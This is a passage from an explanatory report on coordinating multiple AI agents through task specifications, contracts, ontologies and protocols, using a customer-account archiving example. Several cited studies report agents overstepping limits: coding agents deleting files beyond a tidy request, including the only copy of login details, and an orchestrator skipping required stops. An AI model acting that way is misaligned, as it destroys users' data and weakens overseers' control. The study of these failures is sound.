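In the simulation, warnings helped when items came one after another but arrived too late when agents worked simultaneously. In the invoice test, the warning was deliberately vague, while the planner gave the second agent the exact new format. Muku's results therefore don't show how much of the planner's success came from scheduling and how much from better information. A late but detailed warning might also have worked fairly well.

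Agents also have to stay within their scopes. In a separate test where two agents needed the same file, Opus 4.8 left the other agent's file alone and put the new work elsewhere in all five runs. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the boundary was easy to follow.

In the accounts example, the planner would detect that deletion and archiving affect the same records and put the two operations in separate batches. That wouldn't protect the accounts, because if the deletion ran first, there would be nothing left to archive. Muku also wrote the scopes by hand, and the planner can't yet infer them from ordinary instructions. Nobody could list the records that "clean up inactive customer accounts" covers without first deciding what "inactive" means.

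## Writing a task specification that several agents will read alike

Once the manager has decided what "inactive" means, every agent needs to receive that decision in the same words. A *task specification* is a written statement of what to do, who does each part, within what limits, and how someone will judge the result. Suppose the manager chooses archiving but wants to give customers two weeks' warning, and the company splits the job among agents A, B and C. "Clean up inactive customer accounts before the migration" could then become:

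| Item | Specification | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Move less data to the new system without losing customers who may come back. | An agent can't tell which of two permitted actions the manager would prefer. |
| Definitions | An account is inactive if it has had no login and no payment for 365 days. Archiving moves it out of the live database, and staff can restore it. | Agents use different cutoffs, or one of them deletes. |
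| Scope and exclusions | Archive inactive accounts only. Delete nothing. Leave accounts in a legal dispute alone. | An agent also removes old invoices because they look like clutter. |
| Owners | A lists the accounts, B emails their owners, and C archives. Only C may change the database. | Two agents do the same part, or nobody does. |
| Interface | A writes a file, inactive.csv, with the columns customer_id and last_activity. | C looks for a column that A gave another name. |
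| Units | last_activity is a date in UTC, written year-month-day. | One agent reads 03/04 as 3 April and another as 4 March. |
| Order | B emails every owner on the list. At least 14 days later, C checks each account again and archives it if it is still inactive. | C archives a customer who came back because of the email. |
| Acceptance tests | Every account in the earlier backup is now in the live database or the archive. Every archived account was inactive, and its owner had 14 days' warning. | C reports success because it reached the end of its list. |
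| Silence | If these rules don't cover an account, leave it alone, add it to questions.csv and continue with the rest. | Each agent fills the gap in its own way. |

The definition mentions payments because some customers pay every month but never log in. The interface and the units are separate items because two agents can agree on a column's name and still read its contents differently.

Limits on what an agent may do are easy to leave out, because a person would take most of them for granted. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents the same casual request to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of the login details for a live system. Each agent deleted a different set of files, and three deleted the login details. In paired tests, Claude Code never went beyond the request when the prompt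 listed what it was authorised to do, but did so 17.1% of the time without that list. *SNARE* (2026) reports unauthorised actions on about one in five harmless tasks, though its scenarios were built to bring out such behaviour.

Agents don't always keep to limits, even when they are written down. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a benchmark, ANCHOR, on which the best system met 70% of individual constraints but met all of them in only 19% of tasks. Giving A and B read-only access to the database would therefore be safer than relying on the line that reserves changes for C.

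### Two agents, one class

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) measured how the amount of detail in a specification affects whether two agents' code fits together. The tasks were 51 Python classes from an existing benchmark. A class bundles data with the functions, called methods, that work on it. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote half of each class's methods without seeing the other's work, and a program joined the halves and ran the benchmark's tests.

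To make disagreement likely, Chacón Sartori told one agent to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries, which look up each record by a key. Code written for one usually fails on the other. Neither agent could see the constructor, the method that sets up the data, so both had to work out the right structure from the specification. For comparison, a single agent with no imposed preference wrote the whole class with the constructor in view. These are the average shares of tests passed:

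| Detail in the specification | Two agents | One agent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions and worked examples | 58.2% | 88.6% | 30 |
| Full descriptions, no examples | 43.0% | 77.8% | 35 |
| Short descriptions that don't name data structures | 36.5% | 66.0% | 30 |
| Method names and arguments only | 24.6% | 55.8% | 31 |

In one class, the full description included an instruction to add a job to the "job_listings" list, while the short version was "Publish positions". Repeating the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 produced gaps of 25 to 39 points.

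Chacón Sartori concludes that specifications act as a coordination mechanism, but the table only partly supports this. Two agents lost about 34 points as detail was removed, and a single agent, with no other agent to coordinate with, lost about 33. Most of the benefit of detail therefore seems to come from telling an agent what each method should do. If detail mainly helped agents agree, the gap between the single agent and the pair should have narrowed as detail increased, and it didn't.

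To find out what causes the gap, a second experiment on 50 tasks varied whether the agents could see the constructor. Averaged over the four levels of detail, the results were:

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

Two agents splitting the work scored 16 points lower than one agent when the constructor was visible and 20 points lower when it was hidden. Hiding the constructor lowered the score by 11 points for one agent and 15 for two. Chacón Sartori therefore attributes the larger part of the gap to coordination and the smaller part to missing information. On this view, the imposed preferences don't explain the gap, because 16 points remain even when both agents can see the right structure.

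The 16-point drop is a poor estimate of how much splitting work lowers performance when agents don't have opposing preferences, because the prompts in this experiment still contained them. An agent that saw a constructor with a dictionary was told both to keep it exactly as provided and to store collections as lists. Some of the drop may come from this contradiction and not from dividing the work. The experiment didn't include a pair of agents without opposing preferences, which would have separated these two causes. The split agents also ran with more randomness than the single agent. Real agents do have different standing prompts, so the set-up has some basis in practice. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle the contradiction better.

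### Finding conflicts and repairing them

Chacón Sartori also built a detector that compares the structure of the two halves and flags conflicts, such as a list in one and a dictionary in the other, without further calls to a model. Its precision, the share of flagged tasks that later failed, rose from 43.5% with the fullest specification to 96.7% with method names only.

Much of that rise comes from the higher number of failures. With full descriptions, 18 of the 51 tasks failed, so flagging tasks at random would have been right 35% of the time. With names only, 43 failed and random flagging would have been right 84% of the time. The detector still missed 14 of those 43 failures. It can't detect, for example, that two agents' dictionaries have different keys.

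In the repair experiment, two agents with opposing preferences wrote their halves of 53 classes from method names alone. A third agent then merged the halves into one class:

| What the merging agent received besides the code | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Method names | 52.7% |
| Method names and conflict report | 52.7% |
| Full specification | 88.9% |
| Full specification and conflict report | 82.3% |

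One agent writing the class alone from the full specification passed 88.3% of tests. The conflict reports did not improve results, and in one class they made them worse. There, the merging agent passed 14 of 31 tests with the names alone, 2 with the report added, and 30 with the full specification. The report listed where the halves disagreed but not which structure the tests expected, so the agent could not tell which option was right.

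The experiment gives a good reason to hand the complete specification to whoever combines the work, even if the other agents receive only their own parts. It doesn't show that a good specification repairs bad coordination. The merging agent did as well as an agent working alone, but this is unsurprising, because it was a single agent with the whole task and the full specification and could have ignored both halves and written the class again. Two agents that had the full specification from the start passed only 58%.

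### Design by contract

Software engineers have long had a stricter way to write such agreements. In *design by contract*, which Bertrand Meyer developed for ordinary programs, each operation has a *precondition*, which must hold before anyone uses it, and a *postcondition*, which the operation guarantees afterwards. An *invariant* has to remain true throughout. For archiving an account, these could be:

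- Precondition: the account is inactive, and B emailed its owner at least 14 days ago.
- Postcondition: the account is in the archive and no longer in the live database.
- Invariant: every account is in exactly one of the two places.

A contract also helps locate the fault after a failure. If C archives an account that B never emailed, the precondition was false and C shouldn't have started. If the precondition held but the account is missing, the archiving went wrong.

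*Soteria* (2026) attaches preconditions and postconditions to an agent's tools and adds rules about the order of calls. In its example, an agent must look up a reservation before cancelling it. For every call $c$ that cancels reservation $x$, the record must contain an earlier call $g$ that looked up the same reservation:

$$\forall c = \text{Cancel}(x)\;\; \exists g = \text{Get}(x) : g \prec c$$

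Replacing "look up" with "email" and "cancel" with "archive" gives the order rule for the accounts, apart from the 14 days.

A contract can exist only as text in a prompt, or ordinary code can enforce it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) makes this distinction for individual calls to a language model. In the accounts case, the archiving tool could refuse to archive any account with a login or payment in the past 365 days, however C interprets "inactive".

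Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026), in *Skeleton Coding*, show why contracts matter for parallel work. If part $i$ of a program needs $N_i$ tests to pin down its behaviour, and the combination needs $J$ more to rule out parts that don't fit together, the total is

$$N = \sum_i N_i + J$$

If the preconditions and postconditions are complete, $J$ is zero. Any parts that satisfy their own contracts then work together, so agents can write them at the same time without conflict.

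Most contracts for agents are in plain language, however, and plain language leaves gaps. Let $\beta$ be the share of violations that the wording, read literally, allows, and $e$ the rate at which a reviewer misses the rest. The reviewer then accepts a faulty part with probability

$$\varepsilon = \beta + (1-\beta)\,e$$

If $\beta$ is 20% and $e$ is 10%, 28% of faulty parts get through. A perfect reviewer would still accept 20% of them, and only better wording can lower that figure.

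### Contracts agreed before the code

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, tested contracts with teams of three agents building whole code repositories:

1. An agent declares the names, arguments and results of its module before writing it.
2. The harness creates placeholder files from the declaration, so that other agents can build on the module before it exists.
3. When the agent submits its code, the harness compares it with the declaration and rejects provable mismatches.
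4. If the declaration changes, agents that depend on it can't finish until they have read the new version.

Across five models and three benchmarks, teams with contracts passed 52% of hidden tests on average, compared with 47% for a single agent and about 41% for teams that exchanged free-form messages. Only the messaging teams, therefore, showed the coordination gap. They used an estimated 22% of their tokens to rework incompatible decisions at module boundaries.

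The improvement can't be credited to the contracts alone, because the harness also passed useful findings from one agent to another. The contract teams used 46% more tokens than a single agent, and on easy tasks the single agent did best. The checks were also needed, because with Opus 4.6 on one benchmark, the harness caught at least one broken contract in 54% of tasks, even though the agents had declared the interfaces themselves.

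Other systems show more modest results. In Wang, Li and colleagues' *CodeTeam* (2026), one agent decides who owns each file, which interfaces are public and which files may depend on which. The system passed 48% of tests, up from 43% for an earlier system, but no system in the comparison passed every test on any of the 104 tasks. In Lin, Zhao and Shi's *Contract-Coding* (2026), agents turn a vague request into a shared contract, which an agent can change only by proposing an amendment. On the largest of five projects, a game of 15 to 25 files, this succeeded 47% of the time. The coding agent OpenHands succeeded 30% of the time. Gemini Studio, a commercial tool, succeeded 63% of the time, perhaps because one model could hold all the files in its context.

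Software can check names and data types more easily than meaning. A declaration that a function returns a number is true whether the number is in dollars or cents, so the specification also has to define its terms, in a formal vocabulary if possible.

### What a specification costs

Many programmers now practice *spec-driven development*, in which developers and agents write a specification before the code. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 practitioners, online discussions and 266 code repositories. Most practitioners found that agents became more reliable, but they couldn't separate the effect of specifications from improvements in the models. One team reported that runs with specifications used two to three times as many tokens, took about twice as long, and gave no provable improvement in the code.

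Complete specifications seem to help. Ding and Stevens (2026), in *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, rewrote 44 software libraries with a model's help and found that a complete specification was a strong predictor of success. Simple libraries are probably also easier to specify completely, so this may overstate the effect. But when Golatkar and colleagues added correct but overly detailed contracts to their best specification, results got worse, especially for smaller models. People struggle with long documents too. Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specifications only partly or had another agent review them. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three. A person with time to read only part of the specification should probably start with the definitions and acceptance tests.

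Specifications also go out of date. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish this decay from an agent's departure from the specification. In their example, a specification says that a session expires after 30 minutes. If the agent programs 60, it has departed from the specification. If someone later decides on 60 and nobody updates the document, the specification has decayed. In the repositories they studied, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit, though some records lose a file's earlier history when it moves.

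An outdated line in an instruction file can be hard to notice because the agent may still finish the task, only more slowly. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three real examples, including a command that pointed to a test folder that had since moved. In 19 of 40 runs with that command, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its bug fix ran no tests. It usually noticed and recovered, so nearly every run still fixed the bug, but it needed about two extra tool calls, a third more than with the correct command. No agent corrected the file, so the same problem would slow each later run. Correcting the line worked better than deleting it, because without a command the agent had to work out how to run the tests.

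Outdated coding rules do more damage. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested agents on 40 purpose-built projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. Agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex CLI changed working code to fit the outdated file in a quarter of its 80 runs, which broke the original tests in all but three of those runs.

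Adding one sentence that gave existing code precedence over documentation raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The rule was right for these projects because the documentation was always the outdated source. In the accounts case, the manager might want to replace the old retention policy, so the specification should name the document that prevails. It should also carry a version number so that agents can notice when they are working from different copies.

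Automatic checks can catch some decay. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes software that checks on every commit whether, for example, each file belongs to a part of the specification and each import is a declared dependency. Such checks would detect an unplanned file added by an agent, but probably not the manager's change of the cutoff from a year to six months.

The rule for silence covers unforeseen cases only if agents apply it. In the workflow that Abdo and Brom studied, each task listed the files that an agent could change, and the orchestrator was supposed to stop whenever it found a change outside the list. The agents doing the tasks mostly kept to their files. The orchestrator recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped only four times. Many of these changes came from requests that Abdo and Brom had made during the work, so carrying on may often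 have been reasonable, but the orchestrator was deciding for itself when the rule applied.

### Stating the purpose or the steps

A rule can also cover an unforeseen case and give the wrong answer. Suppose a customer replies to B's email, "Please keep my account, I'll be back in the summer", but doesn't log in. The account still meets the definition of inactive. An agent that has only the steps will archive it, but one that also knows the purpose has a reason to put it on the list of questions.

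The purpose isn't enough by itself, however, because deleting accounts would serve one half of it and emailing customers the other.

Experiments on code support telling agents how to structure a result as well as what it should do. Golatkar and colleagues compared specifications that described only a program's behaviour, through examples and tests, with others that also fixed its structure. With the best structural specification, the average share of tests passed rose from 72% to 89% on one benchmark and from 29% to 74% on another. Descriptions of behaviour added at most 9.4 points. In their example, one decision about how to store a table of numbers in memory determines most of the rules for selecting parts of the table. Examples can't directly express that decision.

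These figures probably overstate the benefit of structure, because the researchers derived every specification from a finished program. Someone starting a new project doesn't yet know which structure will work. The agents in the tests also worked alone. Finally, a description of behaviour doesn't explain why someone wants it.

Makers of specification tools mostly advise developers to describe what to build, not how to build it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of specifications include implementation detail anyway, often because the agent wouldn't otherwise know about an internal interface or a company rule. Three quarters of these specifications name particular classes, functions, files or software versions, which go out of date sooner than the purpose does.

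When several agents share a specification, it makes sense to fix the steps where they depend on each other's work or where a mistake would be hard to undo, and to leave the rest open. The accounts specification fixes the columns of the list and the wait between email and archiving, but agent A can search the database however it likes. The specification should also limit how agents use the purpose, because their readings would diverge again if each could override a definition whenever the purpose seemed to call for it. An agent should be able to treat the purpose as a reason to hold back and ask, but not as permission to do something the specification excludes.

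## Agreeing on vocabulary: ontologies and schemas

The accounts specification counts a payment as activity but doesn't define "payment". An agent that counts only card payments could archive a customer who pays by direct debit. The company could add a sentence about direct debits, but the same problem would come up with refunds and failed payments. An *ontology* is an explicit definition of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate, written so that a program can draw conclusions from it.

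### A small ontology for customer accounts

An ontology for the accounts could have four parts:

- Classes, or kinds of things: customers, accounts and events. Logins and payments are kinds of event, and card payments and direct debits are kinds of payment.
- Relations: a customer *owns* an account, and an event *concerns* an account.
- Constraints: every account has exactly one owner, and no account is both live and archived.
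- A definition: an account is inactive if no login or payment in the past 365 days concerns it.

Suppose the database lists event 88 as a direct debit from last month that concerns account 4471. Because every direct debit is a payment in the ontology, a program can infer that event 88 is a payment and therefore that account 4471 isn't inactive. Nobody has to write a separate rule linking direct debits to inactivity. An archiving tool that used this ontology could refuse to archive the account, whatever the agent took "payment" to mean.

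Inferring that an account *is* inactive is harder. In OWL, the standard ontology language for the web, a missing record means only that a fact is unknown, because the record may exist somewhere else. A program that finds no payments can't conclude that there were none unless the designer declares the list of payments complete. If each account is limited to one owner but the data lists two, an OWL program may conclude that both names belong to one person. SHACL, a companion language, checks the data as it stands and would report an error.

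Companies more often use a glossary, which explains each term in a sentence or two, or a schema, which is a fixed format for records that software can check. Each catches different mistakes:

| | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary | An agent that reads it learns that payments count as activity. | Software can't enforce it, and two agents may still apply it differently. |
| Schema | The last_activity field contains "03/04" where the format requires year, month and day. | The field contains a valid date, but it is the last login and the customer has paid since. |
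| Ontology | An agent lists an account as inactive despite a recent direct debit. | The definition isn't what the manager wanted, or the payment never reached the database. |

### One message in four parts

Much of this predates language models. In 1993 Tom Gruber wrote that an agent makes an *ontological commitment* if its observable actions are consistent with an ontology's definitions. Agents that share this commitment don't need to know the same facts or reason in the same way. The emailing agent can know things about customers that the archiving agent doesn't, as long as neither treats an account with a recent payment as inactive.

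Researchers at the time also designed languages for agents to exchange messages. The Knowledge Interchange Format (KIF) was a notation for facts and rules in formal logic. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, put such content inside a message that also identified its purpose. A standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, later developed a similar language called FIPA-ACL. An order to archive an account would have these main parts:

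| Part | Example | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Speech act | request | The sender wants something done and isn't reporting that it happened. |
| Content | (archive account-4471) | Which action to take, and on which account. |
| Language | KIF | How to parse the content. |
| Ontology | customer-accounts, version 2 | Which definitions of "archive" and "account" apply. |

The *speech act* is what the sender does by sending the message, such as asking, informing or promising. *Agent Communication* (Chopra and Singh, 2012) gives the example of the proposition "the door is open", which an agent can state as a fact, request or promise. Likewise, "account 4471 archived" could be a report or an order. An agent that mistakes the order for a report will not archive the account, even if it understands "archived" perfectly.

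KQML and FIPA-ACL each had a small set of speech acts with fixed meanings. Chopra and Singh argue that these meanings rarely suited a particular application, so developers added their own and left them undocumented. Two systems could then exchange valid messages and still misunderstand each other. Chopra and Singh recommend defining speech acts for each application.

### Meanings that others can check

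FIPA-ACL defined its speech acts by what agents believe and intend. For example, an agent may inform another that an account is inactive only if it believes this and doesn't think the other agent already knows.

In *Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1998) noted that agents from different vendors, or even different research projects, couldn't communicate with each other, although such languages had been in use for years. He proposed defining messages by the social interaction between agents rather than by each agent's internal state. The main objection to defining them by internal state, given in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (Singh, 1999), is that nobody can uniformly determine the beliefs and intentions of agents that different people built in different ways. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an agent used "inform" correctly.

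The objection applies at least as strongly to language models. A model's written reasoning is the closest thing to a statement of its beliefs, but agents often do something different from what they write.

The alternative is to define a message by the public commitment it creates. One common notation is

$$C(d, c, p, q)$$

which means that agent $d$ owes agent $c$ the outcome $q$ once condition $p$ holds. If the archiving agent promises to check each account again 14 days after the emailing agent has written to its owner, $p$ is the sent email and $q$ is the second check. Both leave records, so a third party can tell whether the archiving agent kept its promise without knowing what it believed.

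In *GenCoord*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for pairs of agents in Minecraft. In one task, agent A sees an order for a crafting table, and only agent B can see which of them has to make it. An agent proposes its own steps and the steps it wants from its partner. Software checks that the two agents' plans fit together before turning them into commitments. For example, if A promises planks, B owes the finished table only after the software confirms that the planks are in B's inventory.

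An agent that misreads its task can keep its commitment and still fail, because it committed to the wrong thing. Zhu and colleagues therefore check separately whether the agents fulfilled a commitment and whether they completed the original task. If the archiving agent commits to a 90-day cutoff and keeps to it, it has fulfilled its commitment even if the manager wanted a year. Still, the commitment makes the cutoff visible before the agent acts, so someone can object.

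### What current protocols leave open

Current protocols standardise how agents connect and what form their messages take, but they leave most of the meaning to the models.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its inputs. The schema can require the cutoff for inactive accounts to be a whole number of days, but it doesn't specify whether the agent should enter 90 or 365 unless somebody has added that rule.

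Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to one another. Each agent publishes a card that describes its skills, and tasks move through standard states such as "working", "input required" and "completed". All agents can therefore recognise the label "completed", but each still decides when a task counts as completed.

The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), which the standards body Ecma published in December 2025, deliberately avoids a shared ontology. Agents exchange text, images or other data, and each agent's model translates what it receives into that agent's own vocabulary. This lets agents use different versions of an ontology and take on new subjects without changing the protocol. However, a model has to interpret meaning at every exchange, and agents' interpretations can diverge.

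For a small experiment in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) described the same tools to a model either in prose or in a schema with the same information. The schema reduced malformed calls but not valid but unhelpful ones, such as irrelevant searches. They used one very small model that solved no tasks under any condition, so the result only illustrates what a schema alone can do.

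### Does a defined vocabulary help agents?

*Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a schema needs definitions. Ye had agents answer questions about a database of card payments. Many questions depended on a convention that no column name reveals, which is that an empty field in a fee rule means the rule applies to every value of that field. An agent that takes the empty field to mean "unknown" writes a query that runs without errors but returns the wrong fee.

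Ye wrote a file of definitions that agents could look up, then made a copy that left every definition blank but kept the same names, data types, structure and tools. Across four models, restoring the definitions raised accuracy on the hard questions by 26 to 36 points. Compared with the database's schema alone, the blank file and its tools added at most 5 points for two smaller models and about 15 for two stronger ones.

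How the agents received the definitions also mattered. Ye tried pasting the same knowledge into the prompt as one long document. For one model, 98% of queries included every part of the fee rule that the question needed when the agent could look up the rule separately, but only 4% did when the rule was in the document. A company with a long glossary should therefore probably let its agents fetch one term at a time.

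Writing the definitions also exposed seven points that the original manual left unsettled. Ye chose a reading for each and marked the choice in the file. Without such a file, every agent would have to make those choices itself. The benefit was limited to fees, the subject the file covered. Most of the hard questions were about fees, but on the others the file had no detectable advantage over the long document.

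Ye's definitions were mostly prose with some database code. Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoOntologyBench*, tested formal ontologies on nearly 20,000 tasks from fields such as chemistry, biology and software policy. For each task, an agent could build a small ontology, typically with three classes and eleven relations and properties, before answering. These are averages over nine models:

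| What the agent had | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The task only | 36.0% |
| Passages retrieved from the source material | 38.7% |
| An ontology it built | 41.9% |
| Retrieved passages and an ontology it built from them | 44.8% |
| Rules derived from experts' work | 57.8% |

The last row is an upper bound, because the benchmark's correct answers come from the same rules. Adding an ontology to the retrieved passages raised the score by 6.1 points overall, and by almost 12 on tasks that match records from independent sources, such as two chemical databases with different identifiers. Where a source's rules were already in a form that software could run, the ontology made no difference or slightly hurt results. It also raised the cost of each success by about a fifth.

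Shao and colleagues also deliberately put one error into the experts' rules. Success on tasks that depended on the faulty element fell from 79.1% to 55.5%, while success on other tasks hardly changed. If a company gave every agent the same ontology, an error in it would probably affect them all, and comparing their plans wouldn't reveal it.

It is less clear that the formal notation itself helps. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 questions about banking, insurance, healthcare and software businesses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.58 without help, 0.77 with an ontology in the prompt, and 0.83 with the same content as retrieved prose, though the difference between the last two wasn't statistically significant. The researchers tested their own commercial platform, and the model graded its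 own answers, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

The ontology helped most with material that models' training covers least, such as Vietnamese banking rules, but it lowered scores on some standard terms. The score for "combined ratio", a common measure in insurance, fell from 0.81 to 0.50. A company should therefore concentrate on defining terms that it uses in its own way, such as "inactive account", because a model can't work out the company's cutoff from general knowledge.

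The agents in these three experiments worked alone, so the gains were in accuracy, not in agreement between agents. Two studies are more relevant because their agents pass work to one another. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether restrictions on private information still worked after one agent passed the information to another. With a vague restriction such as "use discretion", the receiving agent revealed the information in 38–73% of cases, depending on the model. Explicit restrictions kept this below 15%. A typed field listing who could see each item reduced it to 0 of 48 cases on each of the two main models.

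When the same field named the wrong audiences, the agent revealed the information in 44 of 48 cases, as often as with no restriction. The field was valid in both tests, so the improvement came from naming the right audiences.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, compared three ways for an orchestrator to pass on a user's requirements: free text, the structured format JSON, and a checked list. For the checked list, the orchestrator copied each requirement word for word and translated it into a rule. Code then tested the team's final decision against every rule, allowed one correction, and blocked the decision if it still failed. These are the results when nobody was trying to interfere:

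| Handoff | Qwen3-8B broke a requirement | Qwen3-8B met them all | gpt-oss-20b broke a requirement | gpt-oss-20b met them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 37.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| JSON | 56.2% | 43.8% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Checked list | 14.6% | 47.9% | 11.1% | 63.9% |

In the remaining runs, the system made no decision. JSON helped Qwen3-8B little, if at all. The checked list prevented most of Qwen3-8B's violations, but it mostly did so by blocking bad decisions, since the share of fully correct decisions barely rose. The stronger model, gpt-oss-20b, did worse with the list than with JSON. It sometimes translated a requirement wrongly, and the code then enforced the wrong rule. In 8 of 36 tasks, it produced no usable list.

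When Chen and colleagues supplied a correct list, Qwen3-8B broke no requirements but still failed to reach a decision in about 40% of runs. Both models are small, and larger ones may translate more reliably. A person should still check the formal version of a requirement against the original sentence before software enforces it.

### Translating between vocabularies

Most companies use more than one vocabulary. Sales may record a "customer" where billing records an "account holder" and support records a "contact". If each department's agent keeps its own terms, the company needs *mappings*, which are rules for translating one vocabulary into another.

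The obvious way to check a mapping is to look at the two vocabularies it connects. Heng gives an example in which this fails. Three agents share the design of a steel beam that is 1 metre long:

1. The design agent converts 1 metre to 1,000 millimetres for the fabrication agent.
2. The fabrication agent converts millimetres to inches for the cost agent. It divides by 25 when it should divide by 25.4, and gets 40 inches.
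3. The cost agent correctly converts 40 inches back to metres and gets 1.016 metres.

A quick look at the second step may not reveal the mistake, because 40 inches is a plausible length for the beam. Converting the result back wouldn't reveal it either if the agent multiplies by the same wrong number, since 40 times 25 is 1,000. The error shows up only when the length has gone through every step and returned to the start with a different value.

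Heng proves that a network of reversible translations is consistent exactly when every loop returns what went in. A network can contain a huge number of loops, but nobody has to test them all. First, choose enough links to connect all the agents without forming a loop, and carry a value along them. Then test each remaining link by comparing the values at its two ends. With $V$ agents and $E$ links in a connected network, the number of tests is

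$$E - V + 1$$

The three agents need one test. Seven vocabularies with a mapping between every pair have 21 links and need 15 tests. To compare methods, Heng planted 600 errors in simulated networks. Pairwise checks found none of the errors, checking every loop of up to six links found 66%, and this method found all of them.

A loop that closes can still contain errors. If the cost agent also used 25 millimetres to the inch, the length would come back as exactly 1 metre, but the fabrication agent would still have recorded 40 inches and might cut a beam 1.6 centimetres too long. Errors can also go unnoticed in the common design where every agent translates to and from one central vocabulary. That network has no loops to test, so each mapping needs to be checked against an outside fact, such as the official length of an inch.

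The theorem also covers only translations that an agent can reverse without losing information. If one department calls an account "dormant" after 90 days and another calls it "inactive" after a year, every inactive account is dormant, but some dormant accounts are not yet inactive, so a mapping that treats the two terms as equal is wrong.

Such mistakes are common in public data. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative regularly tests programs on finding equivalent terms in seven ontologies about academic conferences. Heng looked for chains of "same as" links that start at one term and end at a different term in the same ontology. In the accounts case, sales' "customer" might be linked to billing's "account holder", then to support's "contact", and then to sales' "lead". Each link may look reasonable, but together they imply that every lead is a customer.

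Of 45 complete sets of mappings from 2018 to 2024, 23 contained at least one such collision that no check of a single pair could detect. In a typical case from 2025, the chain merged "Author" with "Author of paper". Heng treats a collision as a warning, because two names can refer to the same thing. The warning still seems informative, since 41.7% of links on these chains in the 2025 data were missing from the experts' list of answers, compared with 27.0% of other links. That list is incomplete, so not every missing link is a mistake.

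Language-model agents make the same kind of mistake when they divide the work. Heng built 40 tasks from these collisions. A single agent that saw all the mappings left no collisions, but when a separate agent handled each pair of ontologies, collisions remained in 9 of the 40 tasks. A pairwise check flagged none of those nine tasks, while a check of the whole network flagged all of them.

Repairing them was less successful. The software reported each collision to every agent on the chain, and each agent removed its own link. They deleted 47 links to fix nine tasks, although removing one link from each chain would have been enough. The mappings became slightly less accurate overall. It would be better for one agent or person to decide which link to remove.

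### Whether agents should use natural language at all

Some researchers think that better vocabularies don't go far enough. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that ordinary language is fundamentally unsuited to communication between agents. A model represents its situation internally as long lists of numbers, and writing a message turns these into a short sequence of words. If $h$ is the sender's internal state and $f$ produces the message, two different states can yield the same text:

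$$f(h_1) = f(h_2), \qquad h_1 \neq h_2$$

The receiver then can't recover the original state, and Zhou and colleagues expect such errors to accumulate over a long exchange. They call for models trained from the start to exchange structured information with other agents.

The loss is real, but it doesn't necessarily harm coordination. An agent needs only the distinctions in another agent's state that affect what it should do next. The instruction "Archive accounts with no login or payment for 365 days" leaves out nearly everything the sender computed, but it may still be enough for the job. Formal messages leave things out as well. Zhou and colleagues support their case with theory and other researchers' reports of failures, and don't test an alternative.

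Zhu and colleagues compared a compact formal language with free-form messages. Small models they trained for the task succeeded equally often with both. The formal language cut the median time to reach a commitment by 68%, but writing the same fields in JSON took almost as long as free text, so the saving came mostly from shorter messages. The time saved is a good reason to use a compact code when agents have to coordinate every few seconds, as in a game, but it matters less for a job that includes a two-week wait.

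Zhou and colleagues accept that ordinary language makes it easier for people to follow what agents are doing and step in. The manager can spot a wrong cutoff in a sentence, but probably not in a list of numbers or an unfamiliar code. Ordinary language also lets an agent report something the ontology's designer didn't foresee, such as a customer who asks the company to keep an account until the summer. If limited to predefined terms, the agent would have to leave this out or force it into a category that doesn't fit.

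The company can use both typed fields and sentences in the same job. Account numbers, dates, units, cutoffs and permitted actions can go in the fields, because software can check them and a mistake there can do lasting damage. Reasons, doubts and unusual cases can stay in sentences. If a sentence and a field disagree, the agent should stop and ask, because a valid field can still contain the wrong number.

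## Testing whether two agents use a term in the same way

Agents that share a definition may still apply it differently. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave several models the same 3,000-word moderation policy for the social network Bluesky and had them label posts. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 usually chose the same label, but Qwen3.5 often accepted posts that Gemma 4 called rude. When the models had to justify their labels, Gemma 4 tended to cite the policy's definition of "rude", while Qwen3.5 tended to cite the exceptions.

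Schoenegger and colleagues published a way to test for such differences in February 2026. In their example, a policy agent tells an execution agent to "flag high-risk cases". If the policy agent means any concern but the execution agent flags only severe cases, real threats get through. If the readings are reversed, the execution agent flags many routine cases. In both situations, the agents believe they are enforcing the same policy.

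### The certification procedure

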